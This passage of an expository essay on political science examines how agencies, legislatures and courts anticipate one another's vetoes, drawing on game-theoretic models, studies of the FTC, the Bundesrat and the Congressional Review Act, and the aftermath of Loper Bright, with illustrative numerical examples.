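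Around 1990, political scientists began to analyse this with what are now called separation-of-powers models, games in which each institution moves in turn. Brian Marks worked out when Congress could not reverse a court's decision, as Pablo Spiller and Rafael Gely explain in a survey of this research. In John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan's *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990), an agency moves first. In *A Rational Choice Theory of Supreme Court Statutory Decisions* (1990), Gely and Spiller studied how justices choose between readings of a statute when they know Congress may respond.

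### A rule that no court ever sees

Suppose a food safety agency wants to replace an old rule on storing oysters. On a scale of strictness, the old rule is at 0 and the agency's ideal rule is at 1. The court's ideal point is 0.3, the House's is 0.4 and the Senate's is 0.8. The agency writes a rule. The court then either upholds it or strikes it down and restores the old one. Finally, Congress may pass a statute, which the House drafts and the Senate accepts or rejects. There is no president in this example, and everyone knows everyone else's ideal point.

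Congress moves last, so backward induction starts there. If the rule in force is between 0.4 and 0.8, the chambers can't agree to change it, because the House wants it looser and the Senate wants it stricter. If it is below 0.4, both want it stricter, so the House drafts a statute at 0.4 and the Senate accepts it. Without a court, the agency would write a rule at 0.8, the strictest that Congress would leave alone. If the agency wrote a rule at 1, it would end up with a looser one, because the House would draft a statute at 0.6 and the Senate would accept it.

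Adding the court halves the strictness of the rule, even though the court never hears a case. If the court strikes the rule down, the old rule comes back and Congress replaces it with a statute at 0.4. That is only 0.1 from the court's ideal point, so the court would strike down a rule at 0.5 or 0.8. The agency therefore writes a rule at 0.4. Restaurants would lose if they sued, so none do, and Congress leaves the rule alone.

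The result depends on what Congress would do after a judgment.

| Who drafts the statute | Agency's rule without a court | Agency's rule with a court | Rules struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The Senate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nobody, because Congress is deadlocked | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the Senate drafts the statute, it can get the House to replace the old rule with 0.8. The court then gains nothing by striking down a rule at 0.8, so it has no influence over the agency, although its preferences and legal powers are the same as in the first row. If Congress is deadlocked, striking down the rule leaves the court with 0, so it accepts any rule up to 0.6. Marks also considered how arrangements within Congress affect a court's freedom to impose its preferred policy.

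### When the judges give way

Judges can also anticipate how legislatures will react. Suppose the court can choose its own reading of the existing statute, rather than only uphold or strike down a rule, and the Senate drafts any reply. If the court chooses its favourite, 0.3, both chambers want something stricter, and the Senate can get the House to accept 0.5. If the court chooses 0.4, the chambers can't agree on a change, so the court does better with that reading.

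If judges understand the legislative process, Congress will tend to let their decisions stand. Spiller and Gely describe this as a basic early result of the approach.

The final policy is 0.4 both here and in the case where the agency gave way to the court, and neither record contains a reversal. An observer could tell which institution gave way only by knowing what each one wanted.

### Lawmakers who expect to be annulled

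A legislature usually can't reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute, but it can sometimes ignore the ruling. Georg Vanberg built this possibility into a model in *Legislative-Judicial Relations* (2001) and developed it in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005). In his model, a governing majority decides whether to pass a law, the court decides whether to annul it, and the majority then decides whether to obey. Courts have no police force to enforce their rulings, so they depend on voters to punish a majority that evades them.

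Suppose a law is worth 4 to the majority, and a public backlash against evading the court would cost it 10. The majority will evade an annulment if the chance of a backlash is below 40 per cent. If the law concerns an obscure point of pension accounting, the chance might be 10 per cent. The judges may let that law stand because they expect to be ignored, which would damage their authority. If the law would postpone an election, the chance might be 90 per cent. The majority would have to obey an annulment, and if it expects one, it may drop the law to avoid the embarrassment. The court annuls nothing in either case, but it restrains the majority only in the second. In the model, annulments can happen when the majority is unsure what the court will do.

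Vanberg found some support for this in the decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which was less willing to annul laws in complex policy areas, where voters would find evasion hard to spot. Visibility doesn't deter evasion if voters side with the government. In 1995 the court ruled against compulsory crucifixes in Bavarian classrooms. Many Bavarians were furious with the court, and the state passed a new law that kept the crucifixes up unless parents raised serious objections.

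Alec Stone Sweet calls it "autolimitation" when lawmakers restrain themselves because they expect an annulment. In *Governing with Judges* (2000), he argues that this anticipation draws legislators into debating constitutional law as judges do. Since 1974, 60 deputies or 60 senators in France have been able to refer a newly passed law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect, so the opposition can threaten a referral while a bill is still under debate. In 1982 the Council objected to the compensation that a Socialist government had offered shareholders in companies it was nationalising, and the government had to offer more. This was the kind of visible reversal that Friedrich's rule requires, and it gave later governments reason to anticipate the Council's objections.

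A 1976 German law is harder to interpret. The Social Democrats wanted workers and shareholders to have equal power on the supervisory boards of large companies. Constitutional lawyers warned that this could violate property rights. The law gave workers half the seats but in practice gave the shareholders' side the casting vote. The constitutional court upheld it in 1979 and left open whether a stronger law would also have been valid. Fear of the court may have weakened the law, but the Social Democrats' coalition partners, the Free Democrats, opposed full equality anyway and may also have weakened it.

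American legislators have less reason to be so careful. Federal courts can review a law only after someone with a stake in it sues, often years later, and members of Congress seldom think about the courts when they legislate.

### Comparing friendly and hostile judges

If agencies anticipate courts, they should behave differently under different judges, even when nobody sues. Canes-Wrone (2003), in *Bureaucratic Decisions and the Composition of the Lower Courts*, tested this using the permits that developers need from the Army Corps of Engineers to build on wetlands. Developers who are denied a permit may sue the Corps, and so may environmentalists who object to a permit. Canes-Wrone compared 18,331 permit decisions between 1988 and 1996 with the ideology of the federal district and appeals courts.

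The Corps was 14 per cent less likely to grant a permit where the lower courts were one standard deviation more liberal. This effect was comparable to that of long-recognised influences on agencies.

Canes-Wrone avoided a problem with studying verdicts by looking at what the Corps decided, not just at the few decisions that ended up in court, and measured the judges' preferences separately from the outcomes. The main difficulty is that liberal judges tend to sit in liberal places. Home-state senators have a say in choosing district judges, and the voters who elect those senators may also press the Corps to protect wetlands. But developers can anticipate refusals too. If they didn't apply for their most destructive projects where the courts were liberal, the remaining applications would have been easier to approve, and the study would understate the courts' influence.

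*The Preemptive Power of State Supreme Courts* (Laura Langer and Paul Brace, 2005) looked for the same effect on legislatures. American states differ in both their judges and their laws, so the study could compare which states adopted abortion and death penalty legislation. It found that state supreme courts influenced adoption even without ruling on a law. This is harder to establish than the effect on wetlands permits, because a conservative state is likely to have both conservative legislators and conservative judges. Its legislature may pass few liberal laws because its members dislike them, regardless of the court's views.

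Legislators may also want a court fight. In 2018 Mississippi banned most abortions after 15 weeks, although Supreme Court precedent clearly forbade it. The governor expected a lawsuit almost at once and said that would be fine with him. The lower courts blocked the law, but in 2022 the Supreme Court used the case to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Such laws, like the bills that Congress passes to provoke a presidential veto, show that a proposer can predict a rejection and go ahead anyway.

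Scholars have long disputed whether the Supreme Court itself anticipates Congress's reactions. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth argued that justices simply vote according to their ideology. Segal also found in 1997 that the legislative process almost never gave justices a reason to vote against their own views on a statute. If so, what looks like restraint may just be agreement between judges and legislators. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, argued instead, together with two colleagues, that Congress almost never punishes the Court because the justices already take its preferences into account.

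That argument has the weakness that critics saw in Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions, since a lack of punishment is equally consistent with a Congress that doesn't care. Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011) tested the argument in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*. They used the original votes on each law before the Court and legislators' ideology scores to estimate how much the current Congress supported the law, and they also estimated the justices' own preferences about it. They then compared two reasons for restraint. The Court might fear that Congress would reverse a particular constitutional decision, or that Congress would attack the Court as an institution, for example by cutting its budget or jurisdiction.

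Segal and his coauthors found no sign that the justices worried about reversal, although according to the Jotwell review Congress had overturned about forty constitutional decisions by statute between 1954 and 1990. But the review reports that the Court struck down substantially fewer laws when the median justice was ideologically far from the closer chamber of Congress. A justice who voted purely on ideology would have no reason to respond to that distance. The result is more convincing because Segal had been a leading sceptic of the idea that Congress influences the justices' votes.

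Case selection remains a possible explanation. The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases, and lawyers choose which challenges to bring. Suppose that when Congress is friendly, the Court hears ten strong challenges and ten weak ones, and strikes down the ten laws facing strong challenges. When Congress is hostile, it hears five strong challenges and fifteen weak ones, and strikes down five laws. The rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent, although the justices would have decided each case the same way in either period. This is still anticipation if the justices turned away the other strong challenges because they feared Congress, but not if lawyers stopped bringing them for other reasons. Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman (2006) reduced this problem in *Pulling Punches* by starting with the laws Congress had enacted instead of the cases the Court had heard, and still found that Congress constrained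 the Court.

### Writing rules after *Loper Bright*

From 1984 to 2024, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required American courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*). The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

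Suppose a court thinks 0.4 is the best reading of the oyster statute, but anything up to 0.7 is reasonable. An agency that wanted a strict rule would write 0.7 under *Chevron* and 0.4 after *Loper Bright*. If it predicts the court correctly each time, it loses no cases in either period, so evidence of the change has to come from the rules or the people who write them.

*Loper Bright's Impact*, published in Notice & Comment, summarises law professor Daniel Deacon's interviews with nineteen current and former career officials who had written preambles, the explanations agencies publish with their rules. Most said they had stopped relying on *Chevron* years before the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright*. They defended their reading of a statute as the best one and mentioned deference only as a fallback, if at all. The Court hadn't deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, so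 they had good reason to prepare for *Chevron*'s end. A comparison of rules from just before and just after the decision would miss any changes they had already made.

Some of the officials, nearly all of whom were lawyers, described a change in how they advised their colleagues. They now offered policy staff fewer readings of a statute and told them more often that the law wouldn't support what they wanted. Ideas dropped in those conversations leave no public record. But most of the officials denied that there had been a fundamental change. An agency can often make a decent case that any of several readings is the best one, and many statutes explicitly leave decisions to the agency.

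Ryan Mulvey, lead counsel in the *Loper Bright* litigation, was unconvinced. In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are “Unbothered” By Loper Bright* (2026), he objected that nineteen people are few for such a vast bureaucracy and that officials have an interest in playing down limits on their agencies. He also thought Deacon should have discussed President Trump's deregulatory orders of 2025. These objections are reasonable, though Mulvey has his own interest in the decision being important. But his account of the fishing case fits what the officials said. After the Supreme Court's decision, the fisheries agency repeated its earlier arguments for the same reading of the law.

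The published rules suggest a change in how agencies present their decisions. E&E News' *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* reports that agencies now argue at the top of their draft environmental rules that their reading of the statute is the best one. Porter Wright (2025), a law firm, says other agencies are also giving more detailed justifications, and that the Treasury started earlier, perhaps because it expected *Chevron* to fall. A law firm's selected examples are weak evidence of a general trend. But the Administrative Conference of the United States (2026), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also thought the matter important enough to draft a recommendation on preambles and judicial review, which its members adopted in June (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026).

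There is less evidence that agencies are writing fewer rules. Lucero (2026), in *Treasury's Rule Pace Unchanged After Loper Bright, Atty Says*, reported one lawyer's view that *Loper Bright* had not significantly changed the pace or volume of the Treasury's work, but this doesn't show whether the rules have become more cautious. Republican senators complained that agencies had hardly reacted. The Post-Chevron Working Group's *Post Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) covers 101 agencies and concludes that none had adequately prepared. Twenty didn't reply to the senators, and 27 told them little more than to consult the official register of rules. An agency that gave the senators little information may still have changed how it drafts rules.

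*Chevron* may also have mattered less than its critics and defenders assumed. *FDA After Loper Bright* compares litigation against the Food and Drug Administration before and after the 1984 decision. In the decade before *Chevron*, the agency generally won disputes over what statutes meant, and with one possible exception, none of its losses would clearly have come out differently under *Chevron*. If deference rarely decided the agency's cases, losing it gave the agency little reason to write different rules.

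Even a clear change in the rules would be hard to attribute to *Loper Bright* alone. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, points to several other Supreme Court decisions that have made regulation harder over the past decade. One is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which said that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide major questions. A new president with very different views on regulation also took office seven months after *Loper Bright*.

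### Lawful rules that disappear

An agency that fears courts too much may drop rules that courts would have upheld. Suppose a rule is worth 1 to an agency if a court upholds it and -2 if the agency loses, because of the wasted work and embarrassment. By the formula for proposals given earlier, the agency should go ahead if the chance of winning is at least 2/(1 + 2), or about 67 per cent. If the true chance is 80 per cent but the agency's lawyers put it at 60, they will advise dropping the rule. If the agency drops ten such rules, about eight would have survived a lawsuit.

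If an agency drops rules because its lawyers wrongly expect the courts to strike them down, it won't learn of the mistake from the courts, which never see those rules. A few defeats would correct lawyers who were too optimistic. Bachrach and Baratz's "misanticipated reactions" can therefore last longer when the agency is too cautious.

Forecasting is especially hard while the law is unsettled. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* describes a study of 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. The study found that courts had applied the ruling inconsistently. An agency can respond by writing a longer defence instead of a weaker rule, but that takes staff time and may not work. Phillips and Moffa (2026) cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on companies buying back their own shares. The commission lost in court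 even though it described its staff's efforts to consider the issues.

How often agencies win in court doesn't reliably show whether they are too afraid of judges. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reported that a Justice Department lawyer said appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since the decision. That could mean that judges are less hostile than agencies feared, or that agencies now defend only their safest readings. Many of the rules in those cases presumably predate *Loper Bright*, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the Justice Department can still choose which readings to defend and which losses to appeal.

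An agency may also cite the courts to justify dropping a rule it already dislikes. In April 2025, Trump directed agencies to repeal rules that didn't follow the "single, best meaning" of a statute and rules that they could defend only under *Chevron*, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025). Just Security's *Trump Administration’s Deregulatory Playbook* explains that agency heads were to identify rules that they themselves believed conflicted with ten Supreme Court decisions. In October, according to Notice & Comment, the White House budget office told agencies to consider such rules unlawful, so an agency didn't have to wait for a court to strike a rule down.

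The Endangered Species Act forbids people to harm protected animals, and the government had long defined "harm" to include destroying habitat in ways that kill or injure them. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995, deferring to the agency under *Chevron*. In April 2025 the administration proposed to rescind it on the ground that it wasn't the best reading of the statute. But the Court had said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. The government would therefore have had a strong precedent for keeping the definition, so fear of losing in court is a poor explanation for the proposal.

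## Can a change of principal reveal anticipatory compliance?

The arrival of a new president makes it hard to tell how *Loper Bright* affected agencies' rules, but a change of principal can also help researchers detect anticipatory compliance. If the proposer stays and the proposals move towards the new principal's preferences, the proposer was probably paying attention to whoever held the veto. This eases Simon's measurement problem, because a researcher who knows when the preferences changed can look for a later change in the proposals, even if nobody gave an order.

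Suppose two restaurants change hands but keep their chefs. If an owner vetoes the chef's menu, the restaurant serves a standard plain menu, at 0. Each old owner had an ideal point of 0.4 and would have accepted anything up to 0.8. Each new owner has an ideal point of 0.25 and would accept anything up to 0.5. The first chef prefers 1 but works out what the owner will accept. The second chef prefers 0.8 and knows that neither the old owner nor the new one reads the menus. The numbers in the table are invented, and each quarter has 13 menus.

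| | First chef's average menu | Vetoes | Second chef's average menu | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter under the old owner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| First quarter under the new owner | 0.55 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second quarter under the new owner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two records are identical until the sale. Then the first chef tries 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the new owner vetoes all three, and the chef settles on 0.5. If somebody had told him the new owner's tastes, he would have gone straight to 0.5, and the veto count would have stayed at zero.

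His shift is good evidence that he responds to the new owner, but not that the old one was holding him back, because a chef whose favourite was 0.8 all along would have made the same retreat. To learn about the old owner, we would need a more adventurous successor. If her ideal point were 0.6 and the chef moved from 0.8 to 1, he must have been holding back before. That shift might take longer, because he can't learn from vetoes that she is lenient and has to risk a bolder menu to find out.

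An unchanged menu is ambiguous too. A chef whose favourite was 0.4 would cook it for either owner, however closely he watched them. And if several principals share control, the one who changes may not be the one restraining the proposer. Shipan (2004), in *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence*, modelled agencies that different politicians constrain at different times. In such a model, replacing a committee that wasn't constraining the agency changes nothing, even if the agency is anticipating someone else's reaction.

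### What else changes with the owner

A new owner may bring her own chef, who likes plain food. Or she may keep the old chef but halve the budget, so that the chef can't afford oysters. In both cases the menus move towards her tastes and she may be firmly in control, but no chef has held anything back for fear of a veto. The best evidence therefore comes from proposers who kept their jobs and much the same resources.

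The mix of proposals can change as well. Suppose half of the chef's menus are dinners at 0.8 and half are lunches at 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If the new owner opens for lunch more often, so that three quarters of the menus are lunches, the average falls to 0.5 even though the chef hasn't changed any dishes.

He may also react before the sale. If he hears in November that an owner who prefers plain food will take over in January, he might start simplifying his menus at once, and a comparison of December with January would miss most of the change. Or he might rush out his boldest menus while the old owner can still approve them, and the same comparison would exaggerate the change. A baseline from a year earlier helps with both problems but leaves more time for other things to change.

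Agencies face similar deadlines. O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, describes a rule on truck drivers' working hours that the Federal Highway Administration proposed in August 1992 and withdrew two weeks after President Clinton took office. The timing suggests that the new president mattered, but the proposal had also attracted 67,922 comments and petition signatures, which might have led the agency to withdraw it under any president.

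### The Federal Trade Commission and its overseers

In the 1970s Congress held few hearings on regulatory agencies and paid little attention to their budgets and appointments. Many observers concluded that the agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that Congress would also have little reason to hold hearings if agencies feared its sanctions and behaved accordingly. Their longer paper, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), tested whether agencies acted freely or Congress controlled them, using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising and unfair competition.

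The FTC looked out of control. It had sued the largest oil companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 Congress reacted with hostile hearings, and over the next two years it halted the most controversial projects and curbed the agency's powers.

Weingast and Moran argued that the principal had changed, not the agency. Through the early 1970s, consumer activists dominated the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC, and had encouraged many of the investigations that later caused the trouble. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee was cut from fourteen members to six, and only two of the fourteen remained. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members of Congress on their votes. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's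 average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

They then compared the subcommittee's scores with the types of case the FTC brought. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses. We would expect this if the FTC was following its overseers.

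However, these estimates cover 1964 to 1976, so they end just before the turnover. They test whether the FTC followed smaller changes in the subcommittee's views, and only predict how it would respond to the turnover. A public fight followed. Weingast and Moran attributed it to the many cases already under way, which the agency couldn't quickly abandon, and perhaps to a stubborn new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had been a senior aide to the old committee. The fight could be a slow version of the three vetoes in the restaurant, but it could equally be a conflict between an agency with its own agenda and a Congress that no longer shared it.

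The record of new rules is inconclusive. In *Rules Without Reason* (1982), Muris counted sixteen major rulemakings that the FTC began within fifteen months of a 1975 law confirming its power to make rules. The FTC began three more by the end of 1978 and only one important rulemaking after that. The near-halt after 1978 fits Weingast and Moran's account, but the pace had dropped before the subcommittee changed, perhaps because the staff had all the work they could handle.

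*Regulation*, the magazine that published the shorter account, printed two replies on a letters page titled *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*. Paul Chassy, a law professor, attributed the drop in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of an earlier FTC chairman, and the drop in consumer cases to the agency's move from individual cases to general rules. His explanation for the consumer cases is an example of the lunch-and-dinner problem, since the caseload can change because the agency is using a different tool. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the FTC, objected that the study ignored the House, and that business lobbying and public attitudes to regulation were changing at the same time as the subcommittee. Weingast and Moran replied that a theory based on the agency's internal workings couldn't explain why its mix of cases followed even small year-to-year changes in the subcommittee.

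The political scientist Terry Moe published a longer critique of this "congressional dominance" theory in 1987. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, by Whittington and Carpenter, quotes his objection that such control "may make legislators happy" but doesn't necessarily explain much about why agencies behave as they do. Legislators may simply be lucky that an agency does what they want, like the owner whose chef shares her tastes. Agencies also answer to presidents and courts, and their staff have aims of their own. Chassy had pointed out that the FTC's most activist staff in recent memory served under President Nixon's appointees, so either the agency followed a liberal subcommittee despite a Republican president, or its leaders made the choice themselves.

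Moe's criticism doesn't change the starting point, which is that a lack of hearings doesn't show that an agency is independent. The correlation with the mix of cases is still evidence that Congress had some influence, though graduate students' notes archived as Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* report that the estimates had serious problems and that Weingast and Moran later redid them with another author. The claim that Congress dominated the agency is much harder to defend. Congress may also have been less silent than it seemed, since *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983* (Mitchell 1984) found that its oversight of the FTC had been thorough.

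### When the head of the agency changes

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied seven federal agencies under Presidents Carter and Reagan and found that the output of all seven responded to political change. Appointments mattered more than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

Their later article, *What Do We Do With Applied Research?* (1992), tracks month by month the certificates that the Interstate Commerce Commission issued to let trucking firms enter the market. After Congress relaxed the rules in July 1980, the number rose from about 1,000 a month to between 2,000 and 6,000. In June 1981 Reagan appointed a new chairman, Reese Taylor, who reportedly had close ties to the Teamsters, a union that opposed deregulation. The number fell by 28 per cent the following month and eventually settled 66 per cent below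 its earlier level.

Taylor's defenders said that fewer firms were applying because the market was full. Waterman and Wood answered that a filling market would have produced a gradual decline, not an abrupt one in the month after his appointment. This is a good argument, though a recession also began in July 1981. Given the size and timing of the drop, Taylor was probably responsible for much of it.

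It doesn't follow that anybody was anticipating Taylor. He removed or transferred officials who had supported deregulation, so some of the people preparing decisions had changed too. The study also counts certificates issued, not applications. If firms kept applying and the commission refused them, the number of vetoes rose. If they stopped applying because they expected a refusal, they were complying in advance. A researcher could distinguish these cases by counting applications and refusals, and by checking whether officials who kept their jobs began to recommend different decisions.

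### German governments without a second chamber

German politics offers a cleaner test, because control of the second chamber, the Bundesrat, can change while the government stays in office. The Bundesrat represents the state governments, so its majority changes with state elections. It has an absolute veto over "consent bills", which made up slightly more than half of federal bills. It can only delay the rest, known as "objection bills", unless it rejects them by a two-thirds majority.

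If governments anticipate the Bundesrat's absolute veto, losing their majority there should affect their consent bills, which are subject to that veto, but not their objection bills. Manow and Burkhart (*Legislative Self-Restraint Under Divided Government in Germany, 1976–2002*, 2007) tested this on more than 1,900 bills, leaving out treaties, constitutional amendments and free votes. The Bundesrat vetoed fewer than 3 per cent of consent bills, so they looked instead at how often the main opposition party voted against bills that passed the Bundestag, the first chamber.

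| Who controlled the Bundesrat | Consent bills opposed at first | Consent bills opposed at the final vote | Objection bills opposed at first | Objection bills opposed at the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 32% | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| Neither side | 29% | 20% | 32% | 30% |
| Opposition | 23% | 12% | 31% | 29% |

The stronger the opposition was in the Bundesrat, the less often it fought consent bills in the Bundestag. The first vote took place before a bill reached the Bundesrat, so the fall from 32 to 23 per cent seems to reflect compromises that the government had already made. The further fall to 12 per cent came after open negotiation between the chambers, so anticipation isn't needed to explain it. With policy area, legislative term and European law taken into account, an opposition majority cut the odds of a contested first vote on a consent bill by about 60 per cent but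 had no statistically significant effect on objection bills.

The objection bills help rule out another explanation. Governments often lose state elections because they are unpopular, and an unpopular government might moderate all its bills to win back voters. In that case, the opposition should have fought fewer objection bills too, but if anything it fought more. Control of the Bundesrat also changed several times, under governments of both the left and the right, so a single trend is unlikely to explain the result.

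There are still two reasons to be cautious. First, governments can move contentious material out of consent bills. In 2000 the Social Democrats and Greens split their legislation on same-sex partnerships so that the Bundesrat could block only part of it. Splitting a bill anticipates a veto, but it gives the opposition less than the figures for consent bills suggest. Second, Manow and Burkhart measured votes, not the content of bills. An opposition that controls the Bundesrat may avoid voting against a consent bill in the Bundestag because a no vote would then force it to choose between blocking the bill and backing down. It might therefore vote yes more often without having won any concessions.

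Even so, this is the strongest of these studies, because the proposer stayed and the same government was drafting bills of both kinds.

### A veto that depends on elections

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress quickly overturn a federal agency's rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue another rule in "substantially the same form". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025), the Act also sets a "lookback window", which lets a new Congress review rules issued late in the previous Congress.

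| Year | Rules overturned | Change of president |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton to Bush |
| 2017 | 15, and 1 more in 2018 | Obama to Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump to Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden to Trump |

Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, dates all 16 reversals under the first Trump administration to 2017, but Congress overturned the last rule, a bulletin on car loans, in May 2018. The figure for 2025 comes from Ballotpedia (2025). Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* reports that agencies issued over 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, so Congress has overturned roughly one in 2,600.

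In most of the quiet years, the low count had little to do with what Congress or the agencies wanted, because a president is unlikely to sign away rules written by his own appointees. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that members of Congress introduced over 200 resolutions against rules in 2023 and 2024. President Biden vetoed the 11 that reached him, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Congress was dissatisfied, but it overturned nothing in those two years. Wolfensberger, a commentator on Congress, notes that resolutions succeed when one party holds both chambers and the presidency. But the Democrats held all three in 2009 and overturned none of the Bush administration's rules, so unified control isn't sufficient. Bush's agencies may have been careful in their last months, or the Democrats may not have thought of using a law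 that had worked only once.

Agencies that anticipate this veto have to worry mainly about rules they finish near the end of a president's term. They can protect a contentious rule by publishing it before the lookback window opens, and Biden's agencies published an unusually large number of major rules in the spring of 2024. This is a kind of anticipation, but it may have changed only the rules' dates, not their content.

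Once the window has opened, outgoing officials have little reason to hold back. If they leave a rule unfinished, the next administration can drop it, as Clinton's did with the rule on truck drivers' hours. In the formula for proposals, the loss from a veto, k, is then small compared with the gain from approval, g, so even a slim chance of survival justifies publishing. The ban on similar rules increases the loss, but mostly for whoever runs the agency years later. A burst of overturned rules after an election therefore doesn't show that agencies ignored the veto in the years before it.

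Some officials in 2024 probably didn't know that a veto applied to them. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists two land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management adopted in November 2024, after Trump had won the election. No president had ever signed a resolution against such a plan, and Congress could act only after its audit office, the GAO, had determined that the plans counted as rules. Congress also overturned decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency that allowed California to set stricter vehicle emissions standards. The agency hadn't submitted these decisions to Congress. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* explains that the agency didn't consider them to be rules, and that the GAO had agreed in 2023.

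One of the land-use plans that Congress overturned, for an oil reserve in Alaska, dated from April 2022. Congress could still overturn it because the time limit for a resolution starts only when Congress receives the rule. If agencies have learned from 2025, they will start sending Congress their land-use plans as soon as they adopt them, while a friendly president can still veto any resolution against them.

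## Must a veto be used now and then to stay credible?

Some vetoes evidently stay credible through long disuse better than others. Congress left the Congressional Review Act unused for nearly sixteen years but overturned agency rules with it in 2017, so an agency would have been wrong to ignore it for lack of use. By contrast, British monarchs haven't refused a bill since 1708, and hardly anyone expects the King to start now.

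In the basic bargaining model, a veto stays credible even if it is never used. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be in the person's interest when the time came. Suppose last week's menu is at 0 and the owner's ideal point is 0.4, so she will accept anything up to 0.8. If the chef submits 0.9, signing leaves her 0.5 from her ideal point and refusing leaves her 0.4 from it. She is better off refusing, however long ago she last used her veto, and a chef who knows her tastes knows this too.

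Primo found that repeated offers change nothing when the proposer knows the principal's tastes, which supports this view. In many repeated games, players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. Cameron and McCarty explain that this doesn't work in veto bargaining, because neither side can threaten the other with anything worse than the status quo. The proposer can always keep the status quo by offering nothing, and the principal can keep it by refusing. Term limits may therefore matter little to a president's veto power, since it doesn't depend on how long he will be in office.

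A veto that is unpleasant to cast is weaker, but it still doesn't have to be used to stay credible. If refusing a menu means an argument that is as bad for the owner as 0.1 of distance, she will accept menus up to 0.9 away and refuse anything farther. The chef can work out that limit if he knows how much she dislikes arguments. Using the veto now and then might help if he doesn't know her limit, or if disuse makes refusing more unpleasant.

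### What one refusal can teach

*Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (McCarty, 1997) models why Congress avoids provoking new presidents. The model depends on Congress being unsure how far the president's views are from its own. Congress makes a single offer on each of several bills. The president's views carry over from one bill to the next, so vetoing the first can improve what he gets on the second. He gives up the first bill altogether, unlike a president who vetoes a bill to get a better version of it.

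Suppose the chef submits a lunch menu and then a dinner menu, and dinner matters twice as much to everybody. Both existing menus are at 0 and the chef's ideal point is 1. The owner is probably a moderate with an ideal point of 0.6, but the chef thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her ideal point is 0.25, in which case she would refuse anything above 0.5. If lunch were the only decision, he would offer 1.

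A moderate owner would refuse that lunch because dinner is still to come. If she accepted 1 at both meals, her total distance, counting dinner twice, would be 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. If she refused lunch and the chef took her for the extreme type, he would offer 0.5 for dinner, and her total would be 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. To be sure a moderate owner accepts lunch, the chef must offer her 0.6, exactly what she likes. Once she accepts, he knows her type and serves 1 for dinner.

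This is the "honeymoon" that McCarty's model predicts, with more concessions early in a president's term than later. The moderate owner never casts a veto. The chef gives way at lunch because this owner could gain by vetoing it to build a reputation, so even in this model a principal can benefit from a reputation for toughness without refusing anything. The extreme owner does veto lunch, and then gets a dinner menu she likes no better than the old one.

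The evidence for honeymoons is reasonable but not strong. According to Cameron and McCarty, the 1997 study found that presidents' average support scores in Congress declined over time under divided government but not under unified government. The model predicts this difference, because a president who mostly agrees with Congress has little to gain from seeming tough. McCarty and Poole estimated where proposals from 1961 to 1986 lay on a left-right scale. Congress had to accommodate the president on only 156 of about 5,000 proposals. Those proposals moved away from his views the longer he was in office, while the others showed no clear trend. Within the small group, proposals were if anything less favourable to the president when his approval rating was high, which counts against the obvious rival explanation, falling popularity.

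### Reading some of the menus

The chef may know the owner's tastes perfectly and still doubt that she reads what she signs. Game theorists study such doubt with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to make the effort to check.

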